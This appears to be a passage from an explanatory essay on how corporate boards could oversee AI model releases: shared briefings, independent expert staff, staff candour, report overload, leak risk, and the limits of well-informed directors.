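The three directors who each heard one warning sign would have stopped the release if they had compared notes. A joint briefing would give each of them all three signs, so they wouldn't need to. Laboratory evidence for giving everyone the same information is unusually strong. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in which small groups had to solve a problem. Groups whose members each held different parts of the evidence were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all of it. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew. The participants were usually students who had just met, so the gap may be smaller on a board.

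Getting the same papers does not help directors who cannot understand them. A board could hire a few technical experts who work only for the directors, read the full test results and suggest questions. American law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire advisers at the company's expense. Whether such staff improve decisions about safety is unknown. Five experts at $1 million each would cost 1 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The greater drawback may be that people this skilled could be making the models safer instead.

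The directors' own staff could also filter information. They decide what to pass on, they depend on engineers for data, and they may hope to work for the company later. Directors with good staff may stop asking questions themselves. Assigning one director to supervise the staff makes it clear who is responsible, but any director should be able to see the original results.

### Silence, overload and leaks

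Executives may write down less if they know that directors will read it. There is some evidence of how people react from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. They found that less experienced members came better prepared and brought more data, but engaged less in open debate. They judged the overall effect somewhat positive. However, the committee members were speaking for the public record, while a board's papers normally stay private.

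A reform that makes staff less candid can still leave the board better informed. If it raises the share of recorded bad news that reaches the board from 41 to 90 per cent, but nervous staff record only 70 per cent of bad news, 63 per cent of the total still reaches the board. The board would be worse off only if staff recorded less than 46 per cent. Automatic logs of which tests ran and what they found would further reduce the risk of omissions, because staff don't have to write them. It is harder to keep staff candid about doubts and hunches, so a board may do well to let people discuss those without taking minutes.

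More channels can also give directors more reports than they can handle. Hospital alarms are a severe example of this problem. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 77 intensive-care beds. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false. Nurses who hear that many false alarms learn to ignore them.

A board might receive 400 reports a quarter, of which eight matter, and have time to read 30. If it chose them at random, it would find fewer than one of the eight on average. Staff who picked out 80 per cent of the important reports and 5 per cent of the rest would pass on about 26, including six of the eight. The board therefore needs someone to sort the reports, but if management does it, management regains control of the several new channels the board has paid for.

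Wider access creates a risk of leaks, which is worth taking for some releases but not others. With the invented figures from the earlier leak example, adding six evaluators and three expert staff leads to an expected loss of about 0.43 per release. This is more than the 0.4 that a board could gain from full information about a routine release, but less than the 0.6 it could gain for a novel one. A company can reduce the risk without narrowing the questions. For example, Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI can screen the staff for security. But OpenAI can also use its approval of the team, or its right to redact, to protect itself from embarrassment. Letting the safety committee settle disputes about approvals and redactions would help.

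### When the directors already know

If a company adopted all five reforms and they worked, every director would have read every test of a new model, questioned the evaluators and met the head of safety alone. With nothing hidden from them, the directors might all agree that the model is 90 per cent likely to be safe. If a dangerous release would lose the company 4 but lose everyone together 99, the company could expect to gain 0.5 from releasing the model, while the public could expect to lose 9.

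Directors who put the company first will approve a bad decision that benefits it, even if they receive another report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of something similar, an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the state's case. If the accusation were true of a board, only a change in what the directors want, or in the consequences they face for bad decisions, could affect what they approve.

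Overseers who do put the public first may lack the power to act. Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release themselves, so they could see all the same evidence shortly beforehand and still be unable to prevent it.
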